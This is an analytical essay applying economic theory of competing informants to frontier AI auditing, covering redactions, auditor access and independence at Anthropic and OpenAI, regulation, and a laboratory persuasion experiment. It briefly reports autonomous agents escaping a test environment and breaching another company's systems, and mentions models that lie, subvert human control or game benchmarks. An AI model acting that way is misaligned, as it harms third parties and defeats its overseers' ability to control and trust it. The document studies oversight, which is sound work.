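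Bhattacharya and Mukherjee also find that the decision-maker always prefers experts with extreme agendas. Suppose that the regulator's estimate would be 30% if an auditor stayed silent. An auditor that wants the estimate to be as low as possible reports every finding below 30%. A more moderate auditor, which wants the estimate to be 25%, hides more. It reports only findings between 20% and 30%, because anything lower would move the estimate further from 25% than silence would.

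They also find that an expert who is more likely to know the truth isn't always better for the decision-maker. The regulator infers more from a well-informed auditor's silence, and this can change what the other auditors find worth reporting.

Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026) prove in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* that when opposed auditors may learn the same fact, each discloses strictly less than it would alone. In the example, an auditor that wants a low estimate would, alone, report a finding of 30%, because the regulator would estimate 34% if the auditor stayed silent. With an opponent present, the regulator estimates 30% when both stay silent, so reporting the finding would not lower the estimate. Some decision-makers would therefore be better off with either auditor alone than with both.

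That isn't a general case against rivals. Gentzkow and Kamenica cite a 1998 result by the economist Hyun Song Shin about two adversaries who have independent evidence and can withhold it. Together, the adversaries always give the decision-maker more information than seeing one such piece of evidence directly would.

### Who pays for the search?

If tests cost money, each auditor may leave the testing to others. Suppose that two auditors both want the regulator to decide correctly, and that each test has a 50% chance of giving conclusive proof. The first test reduces wrong decisions from 300 to 150 per 1,000 models, and the second reduces them to 75. If a correct decision is worth 1 to each auditor, the first test is worth 0.15 per model to the auditor that runs it, and the second is worth only 0.075. If a test costs 0.1 per model, only one auditor will run one. Yet the second test would be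 worth 0.15 to the two auditors together, so both would benefit if they could split its cost. Gentzkow and Kamenica describe this as a classic public goods problem. The same calculation applies if tests are free but reports are costly. *Information aggregation with costly reporting* (Osborne, Rosenthal and Stewart, 2016) examines that case for groups with common interests.

Opponents share no goal, so they don't free-ride on each other, but they can still discourage each other from searching. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2017), in *Investment in concealable information by biased experts*, study experts who choose how much to spend on evidence and then whether to reveal it. Each expert's payoff rises or falls in proportion to the decision-maker's belief, as with the insurance charge in the earlier example. Kartik and colleagues find that each expert invests less when others invest more, whether the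 others are allies or opponents.

To see why, suppose one auditor wants a high charge, the regulator expects it to search, and the search has a 50% chance of finding proof.

- If this auditor is alone, its silence lowers the regulator's probability of danger from 30% to 18%. Proof that a dangerous model is dangerous would raise that to 100%, a gain of 0.82.
- If an opponent is also searching, it has nothing to report about a dangerous model. But the regulator knows that it would have reported any proof of safety, so its silence suggests danger. After hearing from neither auditor, the regulator is back at 30%, and proof of danger is worth only 0.70.

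The first auditor finds such proof for 15% of models, so the opponent's presence lowers the value of the first auditor's search from 0.124 per model to 0.105. The value of the opponent's search also falls, from 0.162 to 0.105. If a search costs 0.11, either auditor would run one if it were alone and the regulator expected it to, but they won't both search when both are present.

An auditor with proof of danger thinks the regulator's doubt is mistaken and expects other auditors' reports, or their silence, to partly correct it. It therefore loses less by having no proof of its own, so a regulator may prefer one well-informed auditor to several who each know less, even if those several include opponents.

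This result depends on payoffs being proportional to the regulator's belief. If the regulator can only allow or restrict the model, as in the running example, it allows the model when no auditor discloses a result, whether or not a deployment-minded auditor is present. Proof of danger is worth 1 to the restriction-minded auditor in both cases, so the presence of an opponent doesn't weaken that auditor's incentive to search.

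Testing costs also complicate the case for making auditors publish everything. Xu and Suen (2012), in *Investment in Concealable Information*, point out that a sender who must reveal all its evidence has no reason to collect any if its payoff is proportional to the decision-maker's belief, because good and bad results then cancel out on average. A sender who can hide evidence has to search, because the decision-maker expects it to and will treat silence as a sign of bad results. Letting auditors conceal results can therefore lead to more disclosure, unless the regulator gives them another reason to search, for instance by paying them to advocate for opposite sides.

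### Who pays for the report?

Reporting has its own costs, such as writing up results to a standard that others can check. Emons and Fluet (2011), in *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony*, analyze these costs in a lawsuit over damages. The plaintiff and defendant both know the correct amount, and each can prove it at a fixed cost or stay silent. The judge tries to award the correct amount and initially expects it to follow a bell curve around a known average.

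In the only equilibrium, the plaintiff reports if the correct amount exceeds the average by at least the reporting cost, and the defendant reports if it falls short by at least that much. Otherwise, neither can gain enough to cover the cost, so both stay silent and the judge awards the average. They never both report, because one report is enough to prove the correct amount.

Full disclosure fails, but the missing information may not matter much. If the reporting cost is half a standard deviation of the possible awards, the parties stay silent in 38% of cases, but the judge's expected squared error is only 3% of what it would be with no testimony. If the cost is a full standard deviation, they stay silent in 68% of cases and the error rises to 20% of that no-testimony level.

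A judge could instead order one party to testify, which would always reveal the correct amount and require paying for only one report. Emons and Fluet count both errors and reporting costs as losses to society. They find that ordering testimony is best when accuracy matters a great deal, leaving the choice to the parties is best when it matters moderately, and hearing nobody is best when it matters very little. By this reasoning, a regulator worried about catastrophic mistakes should order a report rather than wait for competing auditors to volunteer one.

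A small reporting cost does little harm in the running example. If both auditors knew the truth, the one who favors restriction would pay to prove the model dangerous whenever it was, so the regulator could infer from silence that the model was safe. Reporting costs are a problem mainly when the regulator has more finely graded options, because an extra report might then change its decision only slightly.

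A regulator may also do better by refusing to hear one side. Emons and Fluet (2016), in *Strategic Communication with Reporting Costs*, show that this places the burden of proof on the other side, whose silence then counts against it. When both sides can report, the facts that go unreported tend to lie in the middle of the range, where the truth is most likely to be. Excluding one side can move them toward a less likely extreme. But this doesn't always help. In the lawsuit with a cost of one standard deviation, excluding one side would raise the remaining error from 20% to 33%.

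The 2026 paper by Kartik and colleagues shows when an additional auditor makes the others disclose less. In its model, each auditor either has evidence, independent of the others' evidence, or has none, and its payoff is proportional to the regulator's belief. If reporting and hiding are free, each auditor hides the same results whether or not others are present, so the regulator always gains from a second auditor. If reporting is costly, each auditor reports less when the others report more because, as with searching, an auditor that stays silent to save money expects the others to correct part of the regulator's mistake.

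In this model, a second auditor can lower the value of the information the regulator receives only if reporting costs an auditor more than hiding does. In one example, a lone auditor reports both strong and moderate evidence for its side. When an opponent joins, each auditor reports only its strongest evidence. The regulator's expected squared error rises from 0.1864 to 0.19, or about 2%, even though the added auditor has opposite interests and evidence of its own. Lowering the reporting cost can also hurt the regulator. In the same example, a slightly higher cost allows an equilibrium in which the regulator does as well as it would with one auditor.

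If auditors are penalized for hiding evidence, each instead discloses more when the others do, and the regulator always benefits from another auditor. Kartik and colleagues cite Honda, which US regulators fined $70 million in 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims. If the penalty is large enough, auditors disclose everything they find.

### Auditors who each see one part

*Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information* (Teja, Ghalme and Gujar, 2026) considers senders who each see only their own part of the state. The senders could be two auditors, A and B, who each test a different model. The regulator can approve one of the models or neither. It gains from approving a safe model, loses the same amount from approving a dangerous one, and gets 0 if it approves neither. Each auditor wants the regulator to approve the model it tests, and commits to how it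 will report before learning whether that model is safe.

The regulator approves whichever model is more likely to be safe, as long as that probability is at least 50%. If they are equally likely, it flips a coin. Honest reporting by both auditors is then an equilibrium if and only if the probability that both models are safe is at least twice the probability that only A's is safe, and at least twice the probability that only B's is.

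This condition reflects what an auditor risks by exaggerating. If A mixes some dangerous models in with the safe ones, it will lose whenever B can prove that B's model is safe. But when B's model is dangerous, A can win approval for some dangerous models as well as the safe ones. A therefore does better by being honest only if both models are safe often enough.

| Probability that both are safe | Only A's is safe | Only B's is safe | Neither is safe | Is honesty an equilibrium? |
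|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | 15% | 15% | 21% | Yes, since 24.5% is more than 15% |
| 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | No, since 12.5% is less than 25% |

In the second case, an honest A would win approval 37.5% of the time. If A always called its model safe while B stayed honest, A would win approval 50% of the time, because the regulator would approve A's model whenever B's was dangerous.

Teja and colleagues' main result is that a regulator can make honesty an equilibrium if it commits in advance to how it will respond to reports. This holds for any prior that rules out none of the four cases. For example, the regulator could approve A's model with a probability equal to the chance that only A's is safe plus half the chance that both are. If the auditors report honestly, the regulator also gets the highest possible payoff.

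This rule makes each auditor's payoff linear in the regulator's beliefs, so neither can gain or lose by being vague. Vague reporting is therefore also an equilibrium. A stricter rule that approves nothing while any doubt remains also meets Teja and colleagues' conditions. Under that rule, an auditor whose rival is honest loses by being vague, but the regulator must be willing to reject a model that it thinks is probably safe.

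### Opinions without evidence

All these results assume that auditors can't make things up. Emons and Fluet's 2011 paper relaxes this assumption by letting parties exaggerate at a cost that rises with the size of the exaggeration. Parties that testify do exaggerate, but the judge can predict by how much and so can work out the truth when it is far enough from the average.

Economists call auditors' reports *cheap talk* when the auditors can say anything for free. A regulator should ignore cheap talk from the two auditors in the running example. If calling a model dangerous could get it restricted, the restriction-minded auditor would call every model dangerous.

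Vijay Krishna and John Morgan showed in 2001 that a decision-maker who hears two informed experts in turn gains nothing from the second if both are biased in the same direction. If their biases are opposed, the two experts can reveal more together than either would alone, unless both are extremists.

The prospects for full disclosure are better when the regulator has several things to decide. According to Gentzkow and Kamenica, Marco Battaglini showed in 2002 that a fully revealing equilibrium usually exists with two experts if the uncertainty has more than one dimension. Suppose that one auditor is biased only about how tightly to restrict a model's biological uses, and another only about its cyber uses. The regulator can ask each auditor about the subject on which it has no bias. Truthful answers from both are then an equilibrium, though there may be others.

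The table below shows the results of changing the baseline assumptions one at a time. "Possible" means full disclosure is an equilibrium but other equilibria may exist. The zero-sum column refers to the auditors' interests before any costs of testing or reporting.

| Baseline assumption | What replaces it | Full disclosure with zero-sum interests? | Full disclosure with shared interests? |
|---|---|---|---|
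| Results are public | Results are private but provable, and the regulator sees every test | Yes, unless payoffs are linear | Possible |
| Auditors start out uninformed | Auditors already have provable results, and the regulator knows it | Yes, if in every state some auditor wants the truth known | Yes, if all want to push the regulator's belief the same way and it is skeptical of silence |
| The regulator knows who has results | The regulator can't tell whether a silent auditor found anything | No, but a large penalty for hiding can restore disclosure of whatever auditors find | No, with the same exception, though like-minded auditors may reveal more than rivals |
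| Tests are free | Auditors pay for tests | Not guaranteed, since rivals may discourage each other from searching | Not guaranteed, since auditors may free-ride |
| Reports are free | Auditors pay to report | Usually not, if the regulator has a fine range of choices | Usually not, for the same reason |
| Every auditor can test everything | Each auditor sees one part of the state | Not guaranteed | Possible for some priors |
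| Reports are provable | Auditors offer only opinions | No, if each wants one decision whatever the truth | No, if all want the same decision whatever the truth; possible with milder biases and several questions |

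## How well do today's frontier AI auditors fit the theory?

The theory has two kinds of players, auditors and a regulator. Today's audits add a third, the developer, which chooses its auditors, limits what they can examine and often influences what they publish. The Federation of American Scientists, in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), complained that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on tests by the companies or by assessors they select. The main arrangements, at Anthropic and OpenAI, were less than two months old in early December 2026, so there is more evidence about their terms than their results.

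### METR's access at Anthropic

In October 2026, Anthropic announced that a team from the nonprofit METR had "employee-like access" inside the company. The team's six members have company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*). Anthropic can't veto the team's reports (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*), but it can require the team to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

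METR previously had weaker rights. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of Anthropic's August risk report for METR. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any passage, but did neither. METR made minor changes to the review but kept all its conclusions. The veto could still have affected the review, because an auditor might leave out anything it expects the developer to block.

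METR's larger study of how fast Anthropic is improving its models began in August. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on it, interviewing about fifteen employees and reviewing internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that progress on well-specified tasks was probably about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have surprised them.

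Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the key evidence from this study. It told METR that it wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

Even with these redactions, outsiders learned something that Anthropic hadn't told them. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than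 two".

METR also published a disagreement with Anthropic about an early warning threshold, though no rival auditor forced it to. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's threshold.

### OpenAI's four pilots

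OpenAI announced agreements with four auditors on November 16, 2026. The table follows Transluce's announcement and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which quotes OpenAI's terms at length.

| Auditor | What it will examine | Main output |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether training encourages models to subvert human control, whether they try to in tests or internal use, and whether their reasoning would give them away | Two public reports |
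| METR | Misbehavior during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with a test of its monitoring systems to follow | Assessments of alignment and monitoring |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | A public report on released models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings for OpenAI's researchers, some of them published |

All four work on alignment and safeguards. None has the job of measuring whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, so these pilots create no competition on that question.

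OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

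Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December. OpenAI must approve the staff it sends, and can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. It will publicly report what access it requested and which requests OpenAI declined. Its complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

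OpenAI can also request delays. In September, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company's principles for assessors included time to fix findings before publication. A delay lets the developer fix a flaw before attackers learn of it, but a regulator that must decide during the delay does so without the finding.

Several researchers told NPR that the pilots fell short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the pilots' scopes were very narrow, that only two of the auditors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded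 evaluations exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the auditors, and that auditors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Transluce also describes its own access as not comparable to an employee's.

The terms are still more open than those OpenAI used a year earlier. The contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) required outside testers to get written approval before publishing. They also made confidential anything a tester learned from an unreleased model, as well as the terms of the agreement, so an auditor would have needed permission even to describe these restrictions.

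### The dispute over publication

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September 2026 that outside evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised "editorial independence" days later. But Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the negotiations, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish (*Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, 2026).

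The companies feared that embedded staff would take proprietary information to competitors. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the information needed to judge a model's risk can overlap with what developers consider crucial intellectual property.

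Reuters relied on anonymous sources, but the published terms support its main point. Anthropic held a veto over METR's earlier review, and OpenAI's 2025 contracts required approval. The developers who participated in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) also approved which non-public information METR could disclose. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), Anthropic responded to the story by acknowledging approving reports by new evaluators, and OpenAI defended redactions as a way to protect confidential information. Two days later, Anthropic announced the METR arrangement without a veto.

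None of this shows that either company wanted to hide a danger, because a developer with nothing to hide would still want to protect its training methods. Redactions are therefore hard for a regulator to interpret.

### What a redaction does to a finding

When a developer removes the evidence for a finding but leaves the conclusion, readers can no longer check the finding and have to trust it.

Suppose an auditor has proof that a model is dangerous but can publish only the word "dangerous". The regulator starts from a probability of 0.3, as in the running example, and thinks there is a 20% chance that this auditor would call every model dangerous. The regulator's probability of danger then rises to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2), or about 0.68, whereas the proof would have raised it to 1. If the regulator instead puts that chance at 50%, its probability of danger rises only to 0.46, and it allows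 the model.

A second auditor can help here. If both call the model dangerous, and each has an independent 50% chance of being biased, the probability that it is dangerous rises to 0.63 and the regulator restricts it. But if the same funders or friendships would bias both auditors together, the second report adds no information and the probability stays at 0.46. Ties between auditors therefore matter more when the evidence is secret.

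The regulator might also treat missing information as bad news, as in unraveling. That reasoning doesn't work for Transluce's tests of internal-only models, because Transluce must stay silent whatever it finds. It works better when OpenAI refuses to confirm something for Apollo Research, since OpenAI could have agreed. Even then, OpenAI might be protecting a trade secret, so the regulator can't safely assume the missing information is bad.

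Competition between auditors can't by itself ensure full disclosure if the developer can remove the same evidence from every report. In the theory, rivals disclose everything because any one of them can reveal what the others withhold. None of them can reveal evidence the developer has removed, however many auditors it invites and however much they disagree.

### How much access an audit needs

The zero-sum result also assumes that each auditor could establish the facts alone. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* tests how well an auditor performs with less access than it wants. The researchers trained small neural networks to act as auditors, varying each network's size, how many queries it could make and how much of the target model's internal workings it could see. They measured the networks' success at three tasks.

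- **Fairness:** The auditor estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people, using 1,650 small models. More queries and a larger auditor helped more than deeper access.
- **Manipulation:** The auditor had to detect when a developer had passed off a model's response to one input as its response to another, using 1,500 small models. Access to internal workings was decisive.
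- **Lies:** The auditor had to tell whether a large language model was lying, using four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Access to one internal layer was crucial, but further layers added little. When the auditor faced new kinds of lies, more access didn't always help, though a larger auditor did.

An auditor with poor access can therefore sometimes match a better-placed rival by running more queries or using more compute. But it can't easily do so when it suspects the developer of tampering with the evidence, which is when a regulator most needs an outside check. These were controlled experiments, mostly on models far smaller than frontier ones, and auditors with better methods might do more with the same access.

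The same researchers describe a case in which outside investigators had very little access. In 2026, autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the only external investigation, three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days on seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. A second team might have asked other questions.

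### Who is the regulator?

The theory has one regulator that reads every report and decides what happens to the model. The European Union comes closest to having one. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and to report serious incidents to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. The act doesn't require developers to hire outside evaluators.

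A code of practice that developers can sign to show compliance goes further by committing them to use independent external evaluators, unless the model is similar enough to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. Signatories also send the AI Office a report on each model, including any available reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows. The auditor's findings therefore normally reach the regulator through the developer. The AI Office has held a workshop on who should count as qualified and independent, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

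Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to evaluate a model itself in some circumstances, or to appoint independent experts to do so. Those experts would work for the regulator, as the theory's auditors effectively do.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a safety framework, such as OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. They must also disclose how far they involved outside evaluators, but they don't have to involve any. They report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The Hugging Face breach didn't qualify because the law's narrow definition centers on death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behavior outside an evaluation.

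Members of the public can also report incidents to the California office, so an auditor could in principle report one without going through the developer. But most audit findings aren't incidents, and the auditor would still have signed a confidentiality agreement. The law protects whistleblowers who are developers' employees, so it probably doesn't protect outside auditors. New York's RAISE Act, which also covers incident reporting, doesn't take effect until January 2027. New York City requires independent audits only for AI software used in hiring and promotion.

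At the federal level, Anthropic and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Such a pledge doesn't give any agency the right to read the auditors' evidence.

An agency with a legal right to that evidence might get it even under a strict contract. OpenAI's 2025 terms let testers make disclosures required by law or court order, provided they tried to limit the disclosure and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings. The terms had no similar exception for an auditor that thought a regulator ought to know. The newer pilots may have different terms, but Transluce names only one recipient of unredacted findings, the committee of OpenAI's own foundation.

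Government institutes offer another route. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members, including Britain, the United States, Japan and the European Union. It completed its first best-practice guidance in July, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). OpenAI says it works with the British and American institutes.

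These institutes don't need a developer's money, and they can talk to other parts of their governments. But the British and American ones began as research and testing bodies without the power to block a model. They have relied on developers' cooperation to test models before release. They could still serve as additional, financially independent auditors.

### What auditors stand to gain or lose

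Contracts and disclosures show auditors' ties to developers, but not the auditors' motives. An auditor that depends on a developer may still report honestly, and one with no financial ties may have strong views about AI.

No auditor in these agreements is known to earn more if it finds a model dangerous. OpenAI says it never makes payment depend on results. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 people, would bar such payments everywhere. Keeping pay independent of results protects auditors from pressure to please the developer, but it also leaves nobody with a financial reason to act as the restriction-minded auditor.

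The clearest candidates for that role are rival developers. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reports that they later came close to a further agreement. Each could gain customers if its tests embarrassed the other. Yet the published results weren't simply hostile. VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* reports one finding that OpenAI's o3 was better aligned than Anthropic's Claude. Rivals that test each other can also retaliate, and both might suffer if their reports led to stricter rules for the whole industry.

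Goodfire has a weaker link of this kind. It now assesses OpenAI, and Anthropic invested in it in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds its stake, a damaging finding about OpenAI could benefit one of Goodfire's owners. But Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined, so Goodfire may have conflicting interests. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's pilot looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI.

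Auditors might also gain attention or donations by exposing a problem. NPR reports that METR's findings about Anthropic led to calls for new regulation, and funders who worry about catastrophic risk may value such influence. This is a guess about incentives. Nothing in METR's reports suggests that it exaggerated, and it stressed that its estimate was uncertain.

The pressures in the other direction are easier to document. A developer can decline to invite an auditor back. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees.

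Money can also tie an auditor to the developer it evaluates. Accenture is a paid evaluator. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its November study but received free use of Anthropic's models, and Transluce isn't accepting payment for its pilot. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better.

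Staff also move between auditors, funders and developers. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) cites Page Hedley, who runs the evaluation group Guidelight after working as an OpenAI adviser and at a philanthropic organization, and Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member who previously advised Transluce. Bak-Coleman also argues that many of these groups grew on money from effective altruism, a movement whose donors have supported work on existential risk. Such links don't show bias in any particular report, but they make it less likely that auditors' biases are independent.

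Fear of losing access or a future job would make every auditor a little more deployment-minded, and in the running example two deployment-minded auditors may tell the regulator nothing. Disclosure itself does harm when it reveals trade secrets or hazardous details, as in the example with malicious outsiders, so even auditors that disagree about a model may withhold information.

Auditors also share an interest in their field's reputation. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that a model may score well only because training taught it to game the benchmarks. Auditors might prefer not to emphasize these limits, though they are already debated publicly, as Cotra's essay shows.

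Competitors for the same work have more reason to raise these doubts. In *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), Avani Desai, who heads a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, claims to have found a "giant loophole" in the White House accord and asks who audits the auditors. Her firm would gain if regulators demanded accreditation, so auditors do have opposed interests on this question.

METR's November reports are the best evidence against a purely cynical view of auditors. METR published conclusions that Anthropic probably didn't welcome and told readers how much Anthropic had removed. An auditor that cares mainly about getting the answer right would disclose everything even without a rival. But outsiders see only what auditors publish, so they can't tell how often auditors soften conclusions or avoid questions.

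### AEF-1 and its critics

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organizations, has tried to set standards for independence. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the forum, whose AEF-1 standard dates from December 2025. People involved in the project pointed Bak-Coleman to AEF-1 after his first post. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, published on December 3, 2026, he argued that the standard is full of loopholes.

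AEF-1's checklist covers staff who "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors", but it doesn't specifically mention people who recently left a developer or are discussing a job with one. The scientific journal PNAS, by comparison, counts any competing interest from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman notes that one evaluator in METR's November study of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job, yet the checklist correctly recorded "No" for simultaneous employment.

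The AEF-1 standard has a general requirement that the evaluator "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation". This could cover a job offer, but it leaves the auditor to decide what is relevant. METR did disclose the talks, and its disclosure is Bak-Coleman's source. He says, however, that the checklist for the Frontier Risk Report, which evaluated OpenAI, doesn't mention another METR contributor's recent job there.

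Another criticism is that AEF-1 doesn't expressly forbid a provider's competitors from controlling the evaluator. It requires that "the system provider did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". An auditor would have to disclose a competitor's equity stake, as Goodfire would if Anthropic still holds one. Bak-Coleman compares this with the rules for American heart guidelines, which let experts with ties to a competing product join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations.

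Conflict-of-interest policies usually try to remove auditors with a stake in the outcome, but the zero-sum result in the theory of competition depends on having two auditors with opposite stakes. An auditor controlled by a competitor could be useful if it had full access, faced an auditor with the opposite bias, and had to publish its evidence. If the developer could redact that evidence, the regulator would be left with a biased opinion, and Bak-Coleman's stricter rule would make more sense.

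He also argues that AEF-1 can't stop the prospect of future access from influencing an audit. Disclosure is a weak remedy because nearly every auditor hopes to be invited back and would have to declare the same conflict.

### The assumptions one by one

The ratings below are judgments about the arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI in early December 2026.

| Assumption | Current practice | Rating |
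|---|---|---|
| Several auditors examine the same question | OpenAI has four auditors whose subjects partly overlap, but only one team investigated the Hugging Face breach | Partly met |
| Tests are free | Developers often supply computing power, but auditors need skilled staff for weeks or months | Partly met |
| Every auditor can run any test, including a rival's | Developers set each auditor's scope and access, so the tests are unlikely to be Blackwell-connected | Unmet |
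| Tests can establish the state | Some dangerous abilities are measurable, but no settled method exists for loss-of-control risk | Partly met |
| The regulator sees how each test works | Auditors plan to publish their methods, but redactions can hide important details | Partly met |
| Results are public | Main conclusions usually are, but developers can redact evidence and OpenAI bars Transluce from publishing on internal-only models | Partly met |
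| Results are true | There is no sign of fabrication, but readers can't check redacted evidence | Probably met |
| Auditors start with no private information | Several have worked with the same developer before | Unmet, though the zero-sum result can survive this |
| Auditors choose their tests simultaneously | OpenAI's pilots overlap in time, but later reports can respond to earlier ones | Partly met |
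| One regulator reads the reports and decides | The EU's AI Office comes close, while American auditors mostly report to developers and the public | Partly met in the EU, unmet in the US |
| The regulator draws the right conclusion from every report | Officials have to interpret technical findings with missing evidence | Unmet |
| At least two auditors want opposite decisions | Rival developers might, but none of the outside auditors clearly does | Unmet |

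## What has happened when rival informants and auditors were tested?

The theory predicts that two completely opposed auditors will disclose everything. The closest evidence on whether people behave this way comes from laboratory experiments with students. Other evidence comes from industries in which private firms check products on the public's behalf, but those firms compete for customers, which has often made their reports worse.

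### Two opposed persuaders in the laboratory

Wu and Ye (2021), in *Competition in Persuasion: An Experiment*, tested the zero-sum prediction on 197 students at the University of Arizona, using a game that resembles the running example. A box holds three red balls and seven blue ones, a computer draws one, and a receiver earns money by guessing its color. A sender who wants the receiver to guess red chooses one of three detectors. The full detector always shows the true color. The partial detector shows red for every red ball and for 20% of blue ones. The third shows nothing. The receiver sees which detector the sender chose and what it showed.

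In the one-sender version, the partial detector is the sender's best choice. It shows red 44% of the time. When it does, the ball is red with probability 0.68, so the receiver should guess red.

The other version adds a second sender, who earns money when the receiver guesses blue. This sender moves after seeing the first sender's detector and result. Its partial detector shows blue for every blue ball and for 20% of red ones. If the first sender's partial detector shows red, the second sender does best to use its partial detector too. If that shows blue, the probability of red falls back to 0.3 and the receiver should guess blue. The first sender would then win only 24% of the time, compared with 30% if it had used the full detector, so the theory predicts that it will reveal everything.

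Each student played 30 rounds. To measure how much the senders revealed, Wu and Ye calculated how often a perfect Bayesian would have guessed correctly.

| | Correct guesses by a perfect Bayesian | Correct guesses by the actual receivers |
|---|---|---|
| No information | 70% | – |
| One sender, predicted | 86% | – |
| One sender, observed | 87.9% | 86% |
| Two opposed senders, observed | 95.6% | 93% |
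| Two opposed senders, predicted | 100% | – |

Adding an opponent closed nearly two-thirds of the gap between what one sender revealed and full disclosure. It also cut the receivers' mistakes from 14% of guesses to 7%. Practice didn't close the rest of the gap. In the last ten rounds, the figure for a perfect Bayesian was still 95.4%.

Most of the improvement came from the second sender's own tests. First senders who faced an opponent used the full detector 34% of the time, the partial one 48% and the useless one 17%. A perfect Bayesian who saw only the first sender's result would have been right 90% of the time, barely more than with a single sender. Wu and Ye suspect that students who kept choosing the useless detector hadn't fully understood the game. When they excluded those students, about half of the improvement came from first senders revealing more.

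First senders had little reason to reveal everything, because their opponents often failed to punish them for holding back. After the first sender's partial detector showed red, second senders made their best reply only 56% of the time and showed nothing 14% of the time. When the two partial detectors disagreed, receivers made the better guess, blue, 77% of the time. As a result, first senders earned about as much from the partial detector as from the full one.

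Wu and Ye reproduced much of this behavior with a model in which people usually choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes, and allow for each other's mistakes. The model correctly predicted that first senders would use the partial detector slightly more than the full one, but wrongly predicted that they would almost never use the useless detector.

The experiment supports the theory's claim that an opponent increases disclosure, but it also suggests that full disclosure depends on everyone responding well. The conditions also favored disclosure, because either sender could reveal the truth at no cost and nobody could hide a result. Auditors who lack a conclusive test could fall much further short of full disclosure.

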